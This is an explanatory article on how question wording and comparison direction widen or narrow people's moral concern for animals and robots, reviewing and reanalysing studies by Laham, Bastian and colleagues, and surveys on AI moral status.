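# How framing widens or narrows moral concern for animals and robots

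## The moral circle, framing and how they are measured

The wording of a question can change which beings people treat as deserving moral concern. In experiments that the psychologist Simon Laham published in 2009, people who decided which beings to exclude ended up with larger circles of moral concern than people who decided which to include. The two questions ought to produce the same answer, since any being that is not excluded is included. Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2018) recount this finding in their review *Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness*. Psychologists have since tried other wordings, comparisons and descriptions, at first with animals and more recently with robots and AI systems.

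The moral circle is the set of beings that a person regards as deserving moral consideration. The metaphor entered psychology through *The Expanding Circle* (1981), a book by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) summarises Singer as arguing that concern spread from kin to tribe, then to nation, humanity and animals, and that people resisted each step because those outside the circle seemed too different from those inside it.

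A being inside the moral circle is a moral patient, which means that others can wrong it. Most adults are also moral agents, because they can do wrong themselves, while a newborn baby is only a patient. To deserve moral consideration in this sense, a being must matter for its own sake and not merely because someone else cares about it. A family car is therefore outside the circle, even if its owner would be angry to see it scratched. The survey in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) used a similar definition and added that the consideration need not equal what a human receives.

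People's moral circles differ in how many kinds of beings they include and in how much concern each being receives. Moral inclusiveness refers to both. Crimston and colleagues call this "moral expansiveness" and describe its breadth and depth.

### Framing, information and the neutral condition

Framing means changing how something is worded or presented while keeping the relevant facts the same. The include and exclude questions are a clear example, as is the direction of a comparison. According to the 2018 review, people show broader concern after comparing animals with humans than after comparing humans with animals.

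An information manipulation gives people different facts or claims about the being itself. For example, telling only one of two groups that a robot feels pain changes what that group believes about the robot. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) lists several manipulations that raised concern for AI systems, including emphasizing their human-likeness, autonomy or capacity to have experiences. Robot researchers often call such manipulations framing too, although most of them add to what the reader knows. Other studies ask about different beings. Pauketat and Anthis (2022) surveyed 300 Americans for *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* and found that people credited future AI systems with more emotional capacity than current ones. Because current and future systems are different things, people can judge them differently without being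 inconsistent.

Results from the two kinds of manipulation should be interpreted differently. Someone who grants a robot more concern after hearing that it feels pain has responded to a reason, though the claim may not be true. If a person's concern changes depending on whether the question says "include" or "exclude", they have responded to the wording without receiving a new reason. In practice, the same text may be information for one person and framing for another. A passage about the social life of cows, for example, will tell some readers something new and only remind others of what they already know.

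Either kind of experiment can show that two groups differ without showing whether a frame widened or narrowed concern. Suppose people asked which of 20 beings to exclude from the circle keep 14 on average, while people asked which to include choose 10. The exclusion question may have widened concern, the inclusion question may have narrowed it, or both. To find out, the researcher needs a neutral condition, in which a comparison group receives no relevant frame. An average of 10 in that group would indicate that the exclusion question widened concern, while an average of 14 would indicate that the inclusion question narrowed it.

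Neutral wording is hard to find because researchers must ask some question to collect judgments about a list of beings. One candidate is to have people mark each being as either inside or outside the moral circle, so that neither answer is the default.

### The circle task and the Moral Expansiveness Scale

The circle task is the simpler of the two main measures. In the inclusion version, participants receive a list of beings and mark those they feel morally obliged to show concern for, for instance by circling their names. In the exclusion version, they cross out those they feel no such obligation toward. The size of a person's moral circle is the number of beings marked in the first version or not crossed out in the second. The framing effect is the difference between the average sizes in the two versions.

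The task is quick, but it treats concern as all or nothing. A participant who would give up a great deal for a dolphin may give the same answer as one who would merely rather not see it hurt. Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues made this objection in *Moral Expansiveness* (2016) and added that earlier versions had covered only part of the range of possible targets, such as animals or beings at the fringes of life. They built the Moral Expansiveness Scale to measure both the breadth and depth of concern.

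The scale has 30 entities in ten groups of three. Six groups are human: family and friends, the in-group (a fellow citizen, a neighbour, a co-worker), the out-group, revered people, stigmatised people and villains. The other four are animals of high sentience (chimpanzee, dolphin, cow), animals of low sentience (chicken, fish, bee), plants, and parts of the environment such as a coral reef. Participants place each entity in one of four zones:

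- Inner circle, 3 points: the highest moral concern, with a personal obligation to ensure the entity's welfare.
- Outer circle, 2 points: moderate concern and a much weaker sense of obligation.
- Fringes of moral concern, 1 point: minimal concern and no obligation.
- Outside the moral boundary, 0 points: no concern, to the point where feeling any would be "extreme or nonsensical".

The total score across all 30 entities ranges from 0 to 90. Two imaginary people might score as follows on the six animals alone.

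| Animal | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 3 | 1 |
| Dolphin | 3 | 1 |
| Cow | 0 | 1 |
| Chicken | 0 | 1 |
| Fish | 0 | 1 |
| Bee | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 6 |

Persons A and B both score six points, A through deep concern for two animals and B through faint concern for all of them. The total combines breadth and depth, so a researcher who reports only the total cannot say whether a frame changed breadth or depth. The circle task would give different results for the two people. A would mark two animals. B has placed every animal inside the boundary, but in a zone that carries no obligation, so on a literal reading of the task B would mark none. An effect on one measure may therefore not appear on the other.

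In the first study with the scale, 117 American adults from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, averaged 44.2 points. Each group of three entities can score up to 9. Family and friends averaged 8.9, the out-group 4.5, high-sentience animals 3.9, low-sentience animals such as a bee 2.6, plants such as a rose bush 2.5, and villains such as a murderer 1.1. Individual totals ranged from 17 to 84, and this wide spread makes a framing effect harder to detect.

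In a second study, Crimston and colleagues also tested whether scores were related to willingness to make personal sacrifices. People with higher totals said they were more willing to donate a kidney (a correlation of .25) and to give money to animal and environmental causes (.35). These correlations are modest and involve only stated intentions, though a later study in the same paper linked the scale to volunteering.

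The scale includes no machines. Its first version included objects such as rocks, but the team removed them because most participants struggled to think about the moral standing of an object and their answers were not very consistent with one another. To measure moral concern for robots, researchers have to add items to the scale or use one of the scales others have made for robots.

### Reading an effect size

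Researchers need a way to compare effects across a count out of 20, a total out of 90 and a rating out of 100. The usual one is the effect size d, the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation:

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their mean, and the pooled standard deviation combines the spread of both groups. A d of 0.5 means that the groups' means are half a standard deviation apart. By a common convention, a d of 0.8 or more is large, 0.5 to 0.8 is medium, and anything less is small.

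In the first study with the scale, men averaged 44.00 points (standard deviation 12.77) and women 44.44 (11.85). The pooled standard deviation was about 12.3, so the 0.44-point difference gives a d of roughly 0.04, which is practically nothing. The 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true difference, ran from 4.97 points in favour of women to 4.09 in favour of men, or in units of d from about 0.40 one way to 0.33 the other. Although the study found no difference between the sexes, its two groups of about sixty people were too small to rule out one of a third of a standard deviation.

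The second study's 119 participants came from the same marketplace as the first sample but averaged 54.13 points, almost ten more. The published means and standard deviations give a d of about 0.78, with an interval from roughly 0.5 to 1.05. This difference arose without any deliberate framing. The list no longer included objects, which may have changed how people judged the remaining entities, and the two samples may have differed in ways nobody recorded. A neutral average borrowed from an earlier paper could therefore make a useless frame look powerful or hide a real effect, so researchers need to randomly assign participants from the same pool to the neutral and framed groups.

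### Agency and experience

Many explanations of why the moral circle widens or narrows rely on mind perception, which is how much mental life people attribute to a being. In 2007 the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner showed participants pictures and short descriptions of 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God, and asked about each one's mental capacities. The answers fell along two dimensions, experience (the capacity to sense and feel) and agency (the capacity to plan and act). *Mind Perception in HRI*, a study of human–robot interaction, lists all the capacities in each dimension. Experience covers hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy, while agency covers self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, thought and communication.

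On this theory, perceived experience makes a being look like a moral patient, and perceived agency makes it look like a moral agent. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, tested the link on 14 AI systems. Both dimensions correlated with moral patiency, but the correlation with experience was more than twice as strong. This doesn't establish that perceived experience causes moral concern, since people may also credit a being with feelings because they already care about it. Other models have one, three or five dimensions, but robot researchers use the two-dimensional model most. It suggests that a description that makes a robot seem able to suffer should raise its standing as a moral patient more than one that makes it seem clever.

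### Where robots and AI systems start

Without any deliberate framing, people place robots and AI systems far from the center of the moral circle. In the 2007 study, participants gave a social robot more agency than a young chimpanzee and about as much experience as a dead person. Ladak and colleagues asked 975 American adults about a wider set of machines. Each participant saw 13 of 26 entities, with a picture and a two-sentence description, and rated on scales from 0 to 100 how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserved. The average of the two ratings was 95.4 for an adult human and 11.7 for a rock. Among the AI systems, it ranged from 18.4 for the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to 35.9 for Jennie, a robotic puppy. Every AI system scored above the rock but below an ant, a river and a corporation. ChatGPT's ratings for experience did not differ significantly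 from the rock's.

Participants read that Jennie offers "companionship and emotional support" and that the Roomba navigates around furniture, so some of the difference between the two robots' ratings may come from these descriptions.

An earlier result was similar. According to Ladak and colleagues, participants in Pauketat and Anthis's study placed "artificial intelligence" and "robots" further from the centre of the moral circle than apple trees and murderers.

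Survey answers look somewhat warmer. The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey. Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli (2024) describe moral concern for AI well-being in its first wave, in 2021, as high relative to what the researchers had predicted. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares two samples from the newest wave, which took place in November and December 2024. Among 1,099 adults recruited to match the US census, average moral concern was 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5. Seventeen per cent believed that sentient AI already exists, 45% did not, and 38% were unsure.

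A figure near the middle of the scale seems inconsistent with a ranking below the ant, probably in part because the questions differ. The survey's earlier waves covered eleven broad types of AI, including digital copies of human brains, which drew more concern than most, whereas Ladak and colleagues asked about products that people can buy or use. The survey also gave respondents no animal to compare the machines with, which may matter too. People's answers depend on how abstract the question is as well. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) raises as an open problem why people accept the possibility of AI sentience more readily in the abstract than in concrete scenarios.

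Measured concern also depends on where participants are recruited. The second sample in the 2024 wave was 1,510 adults from Prolific, the recruitment platform that Ladak and colleagues also used, and their average concern was 2.51. They were more liberal, more educated and more used to AI than the census-matched group, but the demographic factors in the analysis accounted for only about 4% of the gap in concern between the two samples. Random assignment keeps such differences from biasing a comparison between two framed groups, but the effect may not be the same size in the general public, who seem to start from a higher level of concern.

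A low starting point also makes it harder for an experiment on robots to detect narrowed concern than widened concern. A frame can raise concern for a vacuum cleaner by most of the scale but lower it by fewer than 20 points, and many participants will already have answered zero.

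## Asking whom to include or whom to exclude

Laham (2009), in *Expanding the moral circle*, ran three studies of the include and exclude questions, calling the two approaches the inclusion mindset and the exclusion mindset. People in the exclusion mindset kept larger moral circles and then rated various human outgroups (groups they did not belong to) as more worthy of moral treatment.

This later difference is a spillover, because a decision about one kind of being affected concern for another. As Crimston and colleagues describe it, participants who first decided whether various nonhuman animals should be excluded then showed more concern for people of other ethnicities and beliefs.

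Neither Laham's abstract nor the account by Crimston and colleagues gives the size of the difference or mentions a neutral condition. If the studies had no neutral condition, they cannot show which of the two questions changed people's answers.

### Why the two questions give different answers

Decision researchers had found the same gap, the inclusion–exclusion discrepancy, in non-moral judgments. Yaniv and Schul (1997), in *Elimination and inclusion procedures in judgment*, had people narrow down a set of possible answers to a question. Participants kept significantly more candidates when they eliminated the unlikely answers than when they picked out the likely ones. They were also more accurate when eliminating, but a longer list has a better chance of containing the right answer. There is no established correct answer about who belongs in the moral circle, so nobody can use accuracy to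 decide which of Laham's two questions produced the better list.

The same two psychologists proposed an explanation in *Acceptance and Elimination Procedures in Choice* (2000), where participants worked through realistic career decisions. Each procedure implies a different status quo. Options start outside the set when the task is to accept them and inside it when the task is to eliminate them, and people need a reason to move them. Strong options end up in the set under both procedures, and weak ones end up out of it. Middling options tend to stay where they started because people have no decisive reason either way. As predicted, the two procedures differed most for the middling careers.

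The explanation can be modeled with two thresholds. Suppose a person's confidence that a being deserves moral concern runs from 0 to 100. When asked whom to include, the person marks only beings that score 70 or more, and when asked whom to exclude, the person crosses out only beings that score 30 or less. A being at 50 is therefore outside the circle under the first question and inside it under the second. The gap between the two circles is the number of beings that score between 30 and 70, and it would disappear if the two thresholds were the same.

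For *Inclusive and exclusive modes of thinking* (2002), Yaniv, Schul and their co-authors asked respondents during Israel's 1999 parliamentary election to predict either which parties would win seats or which would win none. The exclusion question again produced longer lists of likely winners, and the gap was again larger for parties with middling chances than for clear winners or losers. It was also larger among respondents who knew less about the subject. The two-threshold model can explain this if people who know little have more options they cannot place.

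The election researchers connected their results to the allow–forbid effect, a long-standing puzzle in opinion polling. More people say that a government should "not allow" something than say it should "forbid" it, although the two answers mean the same thing in practice. Here too, people without a firm view may hesitate to choose the active step mentioned in the question.

### A circle that doubles while every opinion stays the same

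A person given a list of 30 beings might be sure that ten of them, such as dogs and chimpanzees, deserve moral concern, and equally sure that another ten, such as moulds and bacteria, do not. She might never have made up her mind about the other ten, which are animals like shrimp and snails.

| Her opinion | Beings on the list | In the circle when asked whom to include | In the circle when asked whom to exclude |
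|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly in | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Uncertain | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Clearly out | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Size of circle | 30 | 10 | 20 |

A person considering 30 beings might actively include ten, actively exclude ten, and be unsure about the rest, such as shrimp. Asking her whom to include gives a moral circle of ten. Asking her whom to exclude gives one of 20, because the beings she is unsure about stay in, though she is no surer about them. Yaniv and Schul call it subcomplementarity when the actively included and actively excluded beings don't add up to the whole set, and in their account this produces the discrepancy.

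A neutral condition would show whether each question widens or narrows the circle, but not whether it changes anyone's opinions. Suppose the respondent instead had to mark every being as in or out, and she guessed "in" for four of the ten she was unsure about. Her circle would then have 14 members, six fewer than with the exclusion question and four more than with the inclusion question, although her opinions are the same in all three versions.

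The wording would hardly affect someone with firmer views. If a person was sure that 14 beings belonged in the moral circle and 14 did not, but was unsure about two, their circle would have 14 members when they were asked whom to include and 16 when they were asked whom to exclude. On this account, the difference measures how many beings they are undecided about.

### Whether concern itself changes

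The default in each task can therefore explain why Laham's circles differed in size, even if nobody cared more or less about any animal. It explains the spillover less well, because leaving a snail on a list by not crossing it out does not raise the rating of a religious minority on a separate question. If the finding is sound, something about the exclusion task must have carried over to the ratings.

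Higher ratings straight after the task may not reflect a lasting change in moral outlook. A participant who has just left snails and frogs inside the moral circle may feel awkward about giving other human beings a low rating. Another may see how many animals she kept in and conclude that she is a generous person. Either reaction would raise the immediate ratings, and either could fade within the hour. Ratings collected some days later would be more informative.

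Laham also found that the size of the moral circle mediated the effect of mindset on the later judgments. Mediation is a statistical claim about a route: the mindset changed the size of the circle, and the size of the circle in turn changed the ratings. In its simplest form the calculation multiplies two quantities:

indirect effect = a × b

Here *a* is the difference in circle size between the two mindsets, and *b* is how much, among people in the same mindset, outgroup ratings rise with each additional being in the circle. If *a* were 10 beings and *b* were 0.03 rating points per being, the indirect effect would be 0.3 points.

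The weak part of the mediation analysis is *b*, the link between how many animals people keep on the list and how they rate outgroups. People with broad sympathies will probably keep more animals and also rate outgroups more favorably, so *b* can be positive even if enlarging someone's circle doesn't change how they rate anyone. The default alone could produce *a*, the effect of mindset on how many animals people keep. The statistics could therefore show an indirect effect even if mindset doesn't change outgroup ratings by enlarging the circle. The difference in outgroup ratings between the two mindsets is better evidence for a change in concern than the mediation analysis.

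Like the spillover, a later experiment suggests that reported moral circles depend on how a task is set up. Crimston and colleagues report that Laham (2013) asked some participants to name three members of their moral circle and others to name 15. Those given the easier task of naming three later reported larger circles, though the two tasks did not differ in whether beings were included or excluded by default. The reviewers attribute the result to ease of retrieval. Examples that come readily to mind seem plentiful, while someone struggling to find a twelfth may conclude that there are not many more. This suggests that reported circles can change because of a fleeting impression, without any new thought about the beings.

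### Replications

There appears to be no published replication of Laham's 2009 studies. The open-science network FORRT keeps an atlas of replication attempts, and its page for the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, which published Laham's paper, lists 58 of the journal's studies but not Laham's.

Replication results for other studies in the same journal are a reason for caution about Laham's 2009 study. The atlas records at least one replication attempt for 38 of the 58 studies. Every attempt failed for 20 of these, every attempt succeeded for 11, and results were mixed for the other seven. Four of the studies also date from 2009, and three of those failed to replicate. These figures don't give the odds for any particular paper, because researchers may prefer to repeat findings they already doubt, but they show that a single set of positive results in this journal has often not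 held up.

One part of Laham's finding needs replication more than the other. Yaniv and Schul's work on quiz-like judgments, careers and elections makes it quite believable that an exclusion question produces a longer list of animals. The earlier research offers no such support for the spillover to human outgroups, which is the part that would show a change in concern.

### Choosing between animals and humans

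Participants asked whom to include or whom to exclude can keep any number of beings, so they can keep the shrimp without giving up a neighbour. A zero-sum task makes concern for animals compete with concern for people, because choosing one being means rejecting another.

Faunalytics' *Empathy For Animals Does Not Have To Be Zero-Sum*, a summary from a research organisation that serves animal advocates, describes two studies of this difference published in *The Journal of Social Psychology*. Both used pictures of human faces and of koalas. The researchers chose koalas because few people think of them as food or pets. In a "Feel" task, participants tried to share the emotions of the human or koala in the picture and wrote three words about those emotions. In a "Describe" task, they wrote three words about the human's or koala's appearance.

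In the first study, about 200 participants completed 20 trials of the Feel task and 20 of the Describe task. On every trial, they had to choose between working with a human and working with a koala. They chose the koala in 33% of the Feel trials and 28% of the Describe trials, and they rated both tasks as more mentally demanding with koalas than with humans.

In the second study, new participants saw 18 humans and 18 koalas one picture at a time, so they no longer had to choose between the two. They chose only whether to feel or to describe. They chose to feel about half the time for koalas and about 42% of the time for humans, so they tended to avoid empathy more with humans. Feeling was more mentally taxing than describing, and this difference was also greater for humans. The researchers told half of the participants that they would later be asked how much money they would donate to help,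 but this made no significant difference to their choices.

The researchers concluded that people find empathy for animals easier, and choose it more often, when it doesn't compete with empathy for humans. They suggest that preferring an animal to a person feels difficult because it breaks a social norm. That may be right, but the difference between the two studies' percentages doesn't give the size of a framing effect, because the studies measured different choices. The 33% is the share of trials in which people preferred a koala to a human, while the 50% is the share in which they preferred feeling to describing.

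Participants also avoided koalas in the Describe trials, slightly more often than in the Feel trials, even though describing a koala's ears requires no empathy. Participants in the first study may therefore have chosen humans partly because they preferred looking at human faces. A better experiment would randomly assign people to the competing or the separate version and then measure everyone's concern for koalas in the same way.

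Humans and animals do sometimes compete. Crimston and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Susan Opotow in which people were more likely to deny a being moral standing when its needs conflicted with their own, for example over valuable land that was also an animal's habitat. Telling people about such a conflict informs them, but presenting concern for koalas as a loss for humans when the two aren't competing is much closer to framing. Faunalytics advises animal advocates to avoid zero-sum depictions, though neither study tested a campaign message or asked who belongs in the moral circle.

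### Putting robots on the list

Nobody seems to have run the include-or-exclude task with robots among the beings listed. According to *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022), Laham's list contained various nonhumans but no artificial entities. Medical Xpress' *How we decide who and what we care about* (2018), an article on whether robots could ever enter the moral circle, named the inclusion and exclusion mindsets among the forces that shape the circle but reported no experiment applying them to robots. Robot researchers Wallkötter and colleagues later called the link between these mindsets and robots unexplored.

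The two-threshold model predicts that the choice of question changes the answers only of people who are undecided. Suppose that, of 100 people, 5 are sure that a robot belongs in the moral circle, 70 are sure that it does not, and 25 are undecided. If asked whom to include, 5 would mark the robot. If asked whom to exclude, 70 would cross it out and 30 would leave it in. The 25 undecided people account for the whole difference, yet the exclusion question would make support for including the robot look six times as high. If 95 of the 100 were sure that robots belong outside, the gap could be no larger than five people.

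The average ratings in existing surveys don't show which of these cases is closer to the truth. The Roomba's low average in the study by Ladak and colleagues could come from many people who all feel slightly unsure, or from a large majority who gave it nothing and a minority who gave it a good deal. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* describes people as routinely excluding AI systems from the moral circle while expressing some concern for their welfare and rights, which is consistent with both clear exclusions and uncertain cases. The type of machine probably matters too, with a robotic puppy leaving more people undecided than a vacuum cleaner does.

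The election study suggests that the gap should be wider among people who know little about robots. If so, an exclusion question would produce the most generous-looking results among people who had thought least about robots. Laham's spillover suggests another experiment, in which people include or exclude animals and then rate robots on a separate scale. Because robots would not be on the list, any rise in their ratings would be harder to attribute to people leaving them there by default.

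## Comparing animals to humans or humans to animals

People tend to see more similarity when they compare animals to humans than when they compare humans to animals, even though a cow should resemble a human as much as a human resembles a cow. A few experiments suggest that people also show more concern for animals when they compare animals to humans.

### Why similarity depends on direction

In the statement "a is like b", a is the subject and b is the referent. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, observed that people usually choose the more prominent of two things as the referent. They say that a son resembles his father, but seldom the other way around. Of 69 Israeli students Tversky asked, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse.

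The direction of a comparison also affects how similar two things seem. Two groups of 77 students rated the similarity of the same 21 pairs of countries, with the order in each pair reversed for one group. Average ratings were significantly higher when the less prominent country was compared to the more prominent one. A similar asymmetry appeared when 32 people judged whether two letters, each flashed for about a millisecond, were the same. One letter in each pair was a standard that they knew in advance. They wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4% when the other letter contained the standard. Habits of speech are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

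Tversky's contrast model treats each thing as a set of features and calculates similarity from them:

S(a,b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A)

S(a,b) is how similar a seems to b. A∩B is the set of features they share, A−B those that only a has, and B−A those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, in the simplest case by counting them. The weights θ, α and β determine how much each set matters. Tversky assumed that α is greater than β in a directional comparison, because people judging how similar a is to b focus on a. Features that only a has then reduce similarity more than features that only b has.

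Suppose someone can think of six features that animals and humans share, two that only animals have and eight that only humans have. If θ is 1, α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, comparing animals to humans gives a different result from comparing humans to animals.

| Part of the calculation | Animals compared to humans | Humans compared to animals |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | 1 × 6 = 6 | 1 × 6 = 6 |
| Only the subject has them | −0.8 × 2 = −1.6 | −0.8 × 8 = −6.4 |
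| Only the referent has them | −0.2 × 8 = −1.6 | −0.2 × 2 = −0.4 |
| Similarity | 2.8 | −0.8 |

The scale has no meaningful zero, so the negative score doesn't mean that humans are the opposite of animals. Only the gap of 3.6 matters, which is the difference between the two weights (0.6) multiplied by the difference between the numbers of unique features (6). The shared features don't affect the gap because they count equally in both directions.

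The gap would disappear if the two weights were equal, as Tversky expected for questions with no direction, such as "How similar are humans and animals to each other?" It would also disappear for someone who could name as many unique features of animals as of humans. A zoologist should therefore show a smaller gap than a student who rarely thinks about animals.

These predictions depend on knowing which features a person has in mind. *On the similarity of features*, a critique of the model, argues that people identify features partly by judging similarity, so nobody can list them independently of the comparison. The six, two and eight in the example are invented, and a researcher could not simply measure the real numbers. Researchers can still use the model to predict which direction of comparison will make the two things seem more similar, as long as it is clear which is more prominent.

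### From similarity to moral concern

Bastian, Costello and colleagues (2012), in *When Closing the Human–Animal Divide Expands Moral Concern*, started from an Australian television advertisement for red meat that showed the actor Sam Neill dancing with an orangutan and presented the taste for meat as an instinct. If seeing similarities between humans and animals increases concern for animals, the advertisement might be expected to put viewers off meat. Yet the campaign was widely considered a success, although many other things affect meat sales. The researchers proposed that the advertisement compared humans to animals, and that only comparing animals to humans increases concern.

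They reasoned that most people know more about humans than about other animals, so comparing animals to humans makes the two seem more similar than comparing humans to animals does. Seeing the similarity draws attention to what the two have in common. People generally think that humans and animals share sensation, such as pain and hunger, and that intellect sets humans apart. Thinking about an animal's capacity for sensation should then increase moral concern for it.

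The contrast model supports only the first part of this argument. The shared features are the same in both directions, so the formula doesn't make an animal's sensations more noticeable when the animal is the subject. Bastian and colleagues must also assume that comparing animals to humans brings the shared qualities to mind more easily.

The direction of a comparison may also change its meaning. In Tversky's example, "a man is like a tree" implies that people have roots, while "a tree is like a man" implies that a tree has a life history. Similarly, "animals are like humans" may suggest that animals have rich inner lives, while "humans are like animals" may suggest that people act on instinct. If readers understand them this way, the two comparisons make different claims, and readers who react to them differently are partly responding to different information.

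### Three studies of the human–animal comparison

In Study 1, 36 Australian students spent ten minutes writing about how humans and animals are similar. They were free to compare animals to humans or humans to animals, and two raters who did not know the hypothesis sorted the essays by which comparison each mainly made. The students also did the inclusion version of the circle task with a list of 26 animals and rated a cow's capacity for nine kinds of sensation and nine kinds of intellect from 1 to 7.

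Students who had compared animals to humans included an average of 20.44 animals, while those who had compared humans to animals included 14.06 (d = 0.94). The first group also attributed more sensation to the cow (6.15 against 5.43), but the difference for intellect (4.08 against 3.38) was not significant. The paper reports groups of 17 and 18 students, one short of the total of 36, but the published test statistic fits two groups of 18, so the 17 is probably a mistake.

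The students chose the direction of the comparison themselves, so Study 1 can't show that the direction affected their answers. People who already care about animals may find it more natural to write about how animals resemble us.

In Study 2, the researchers assigned students to read one of two editorials, which compared either animals to humans or humans to animals. Both described humans and animals as seeking pleasure and avoiding pain. The first added that animals make choices and understand abstract concepts, and the second added that basic instincts influence much of human behaviour. The analysis covered 49 students, none of them vegetarian. Those who read that animals are like humans included 15.00 animals on average, compared with 10.08 in the other group (d = 0.71).

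Bastian and colleagues acknowledged that the editorials differed in content as well as in the direction of comparison. Even so, the students who read the extra claims about animal intelligence don't seem to have simply believed them. They rated a cow's or sheep's intellect no higher than the other group did (3.23 against 3.48). They did rate its capacity for sensation higher (5.39 against 4.61), although both editorials mentioned pain and pleasure.

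Study 3 had a neutral condition and no editorials. The researchers randomly assigned Canadian psychology students to write about one of three questions: "What makes animals similar to humans?", "What makes humans similar to animals?" or, in the neutral condition, "What makes telephones similar to computers?" After they excluded 13 vegetarians and vegans, the three groups had 40, 34 and 35 members.

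| Average in Study 3 | Animals compared to humans | Humans compared to animals | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived similarity of animals to humans (1 to 7) | 5.13 | 4.38 | 4.34 |
| Animals in the moral circle | 14.60 | 10.71 | 10.86 |
| Speciesism (1 to 5) | 2.15 | 2.61 | 2.54 |
| Concern for human outgroups (0 to 100) | 82.75 | 71.36 | 76.97 |

Comparing animals to humans widened students' moral circle by 3.74 animals relative to the neutral condition (d = 0.61), while comparing humans to animals made almost no difference. The pattern was the same for speciesism, which means giving a being less moral weight because of its species. Students who had compared animals to humans scored well below both other groups on a 20-item speciesism scale, which included an item on whether it is acceptable to raise cattle, chickens and pigs for food.

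The sample was too small to give precise estimates. Based on the published means and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the widening effect runs from about 1 to 6.5 animals. For the reverse comparison, it runs from a narrowing of about three animals to a widening of just under three. Study 3 therefore found no sign that comparing humans to animals narrows concern, but it could have missed an effect of up to half a standard deviation.

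It is also unclear whether the direction of the comparison itself widened moral concern. A student who answers "What makes animals similar to humans?" probably writes mostly about animals, while one who answers the reverse question may write mostly about people. Thinking about animals for several minutes could increase concern for them without changing how similar to humans they seem. A fourth group that described animals without comparing them to humans would help separate these explanations.

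### Two participants missing from Study 2

Study 2 began with 52 students. The researchers excluded one vegetarian and then two students from the group that had read that humans are like animals. Those two had each circled more than 23 animals, over two standard deviations above their group's average of about 10. Excluding them further lowered the average of the group that had already circled fewer animals.

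Bastian and colleagues do not report the result with these students included, but it can be estimated from their published figures. If each of the two circled 24 animals, the lowest number consistent with the exclusion, their group's average rises from 10.08 to about 11.2 and its standard deviation from 4.84 to about 6.0. The difference between the groups falls from 4.9 animals to 3.8. The t statistic, which divides the difference by its standard error, drops from 2.44 to about 1.8, and the p-value rises from .019 to about .07, above the usual .05 threshold for statistical significance. If the two students circled more than 24 animals, the result is even weaker.

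Evidence that someone misunderstood the task may be a good reason to remove an outlier, but a large circle is not such evidence. In Study 1, students who had compared animals to humans included more than 20 animals on average, so 24 is a believable answer. The exclusion rule could also hardly have affected the other group in Study 2, because two standard deviations above that group's average would be 32 animals, more than the 26 on the original list.

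Including the two students in Study 2 still leaves a difference of 3.8 animals, almost the same as the 3.9 between the two directions in Study 3. But Study 2 could not then establish the effect alone, and most of the support would come from the 109 students in Study 3.

### Does attributed sensation explain the effect?

Bastian and colleagues used mediation analyses to test whether comparing animals to humans widens the moral circle by making people attribute more sensation to animals. When the analyses controlled for sensation ratings, the standardised link between the direction of comparison and circle size fell from .42 to .28 in Study 1 and from .34 to .24 in Study 2. At face value, attributed sensation explains about a third of the difference in circle size in each study.

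These figures don't show that attributing sensation to animals caused the change. The students appear to have rated the animal's mind after the circle task, so their answers on the task could have influenced the ratings. Someone who has just circled 20 animals may describe a cow as sensitive to be consistent. A general fondness for animals could also raise both scores, as it could in Laham's mediation analysis.

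The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% interval for the indirect effect in Study 2 runs from 0.09 to 3.51 animals, so it barely excludes zero even after the researchers removed two students. Study 3, the only study with a neutral condition, did not measure attributed sensation, so it can't show whether the comparison made animals seem more able to feel. A better test of this step would directly change people's beliefs about an animal's feelings and then measure their concern.

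### Effects on concern for other people

The editorials in Study 2 came from earlier research on prejudice. Costello and Hodson (2010), in *Exploring the roots of dehumanization*, proposed that likening people to animals degrades them only because people regard animals as inferior. If so, raising the status of animals should make the comparison less degrading. Dehumanization here means seeing another group as less human than one's own. It can be as blatant as calling them vermin, or as subtle as crediting them with fewer emotions that people consider uniquely human, such as remorse.

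In Costello's (2012) experiment, reported in *Determinants and Consequences of Dehumanization*, each participant read an editorial that presented animals as similar to humans, humans as similar to animals, animals as inferior to humans, or humans as superior to animals. Participants who read that animals are similar to humans were less likely than the others to deny immigrants uniquely human traits and emotions. None of the four editorials was neutral, so it isn't clear which of them changed people's views.

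Study 3 did have a neutral condition for this question. Students rated how likely they would be to intervene or take a stand if others treated members of five groups unfairly, including immigrants, Muslims and Aboriginal people. Among the 90 students who did not belong to any of these groups, concern was higher after comparing animals to humans than after comparing humans to animals (d = 0.66). The published p-value of .011 seems not to include the correction for multiple comparisons named in the paper, which would raise it to about .03. Neither comparison led to significantly different concern from the neutral condition, so the study doesn't show that either frame changed concern for people.

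Hodson and Dhont (2023), in *An integrated psychology of (animalistic) dehumanization requires a focus on human-animal relations*, cite both papers when they warn that comparing humans to animals can worsen attitudes between groups of people. The warning may be right, but Study 3 is weak evidence for it. Although the average fell from 76.97 in the neutral condition to 71.36, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = .22).

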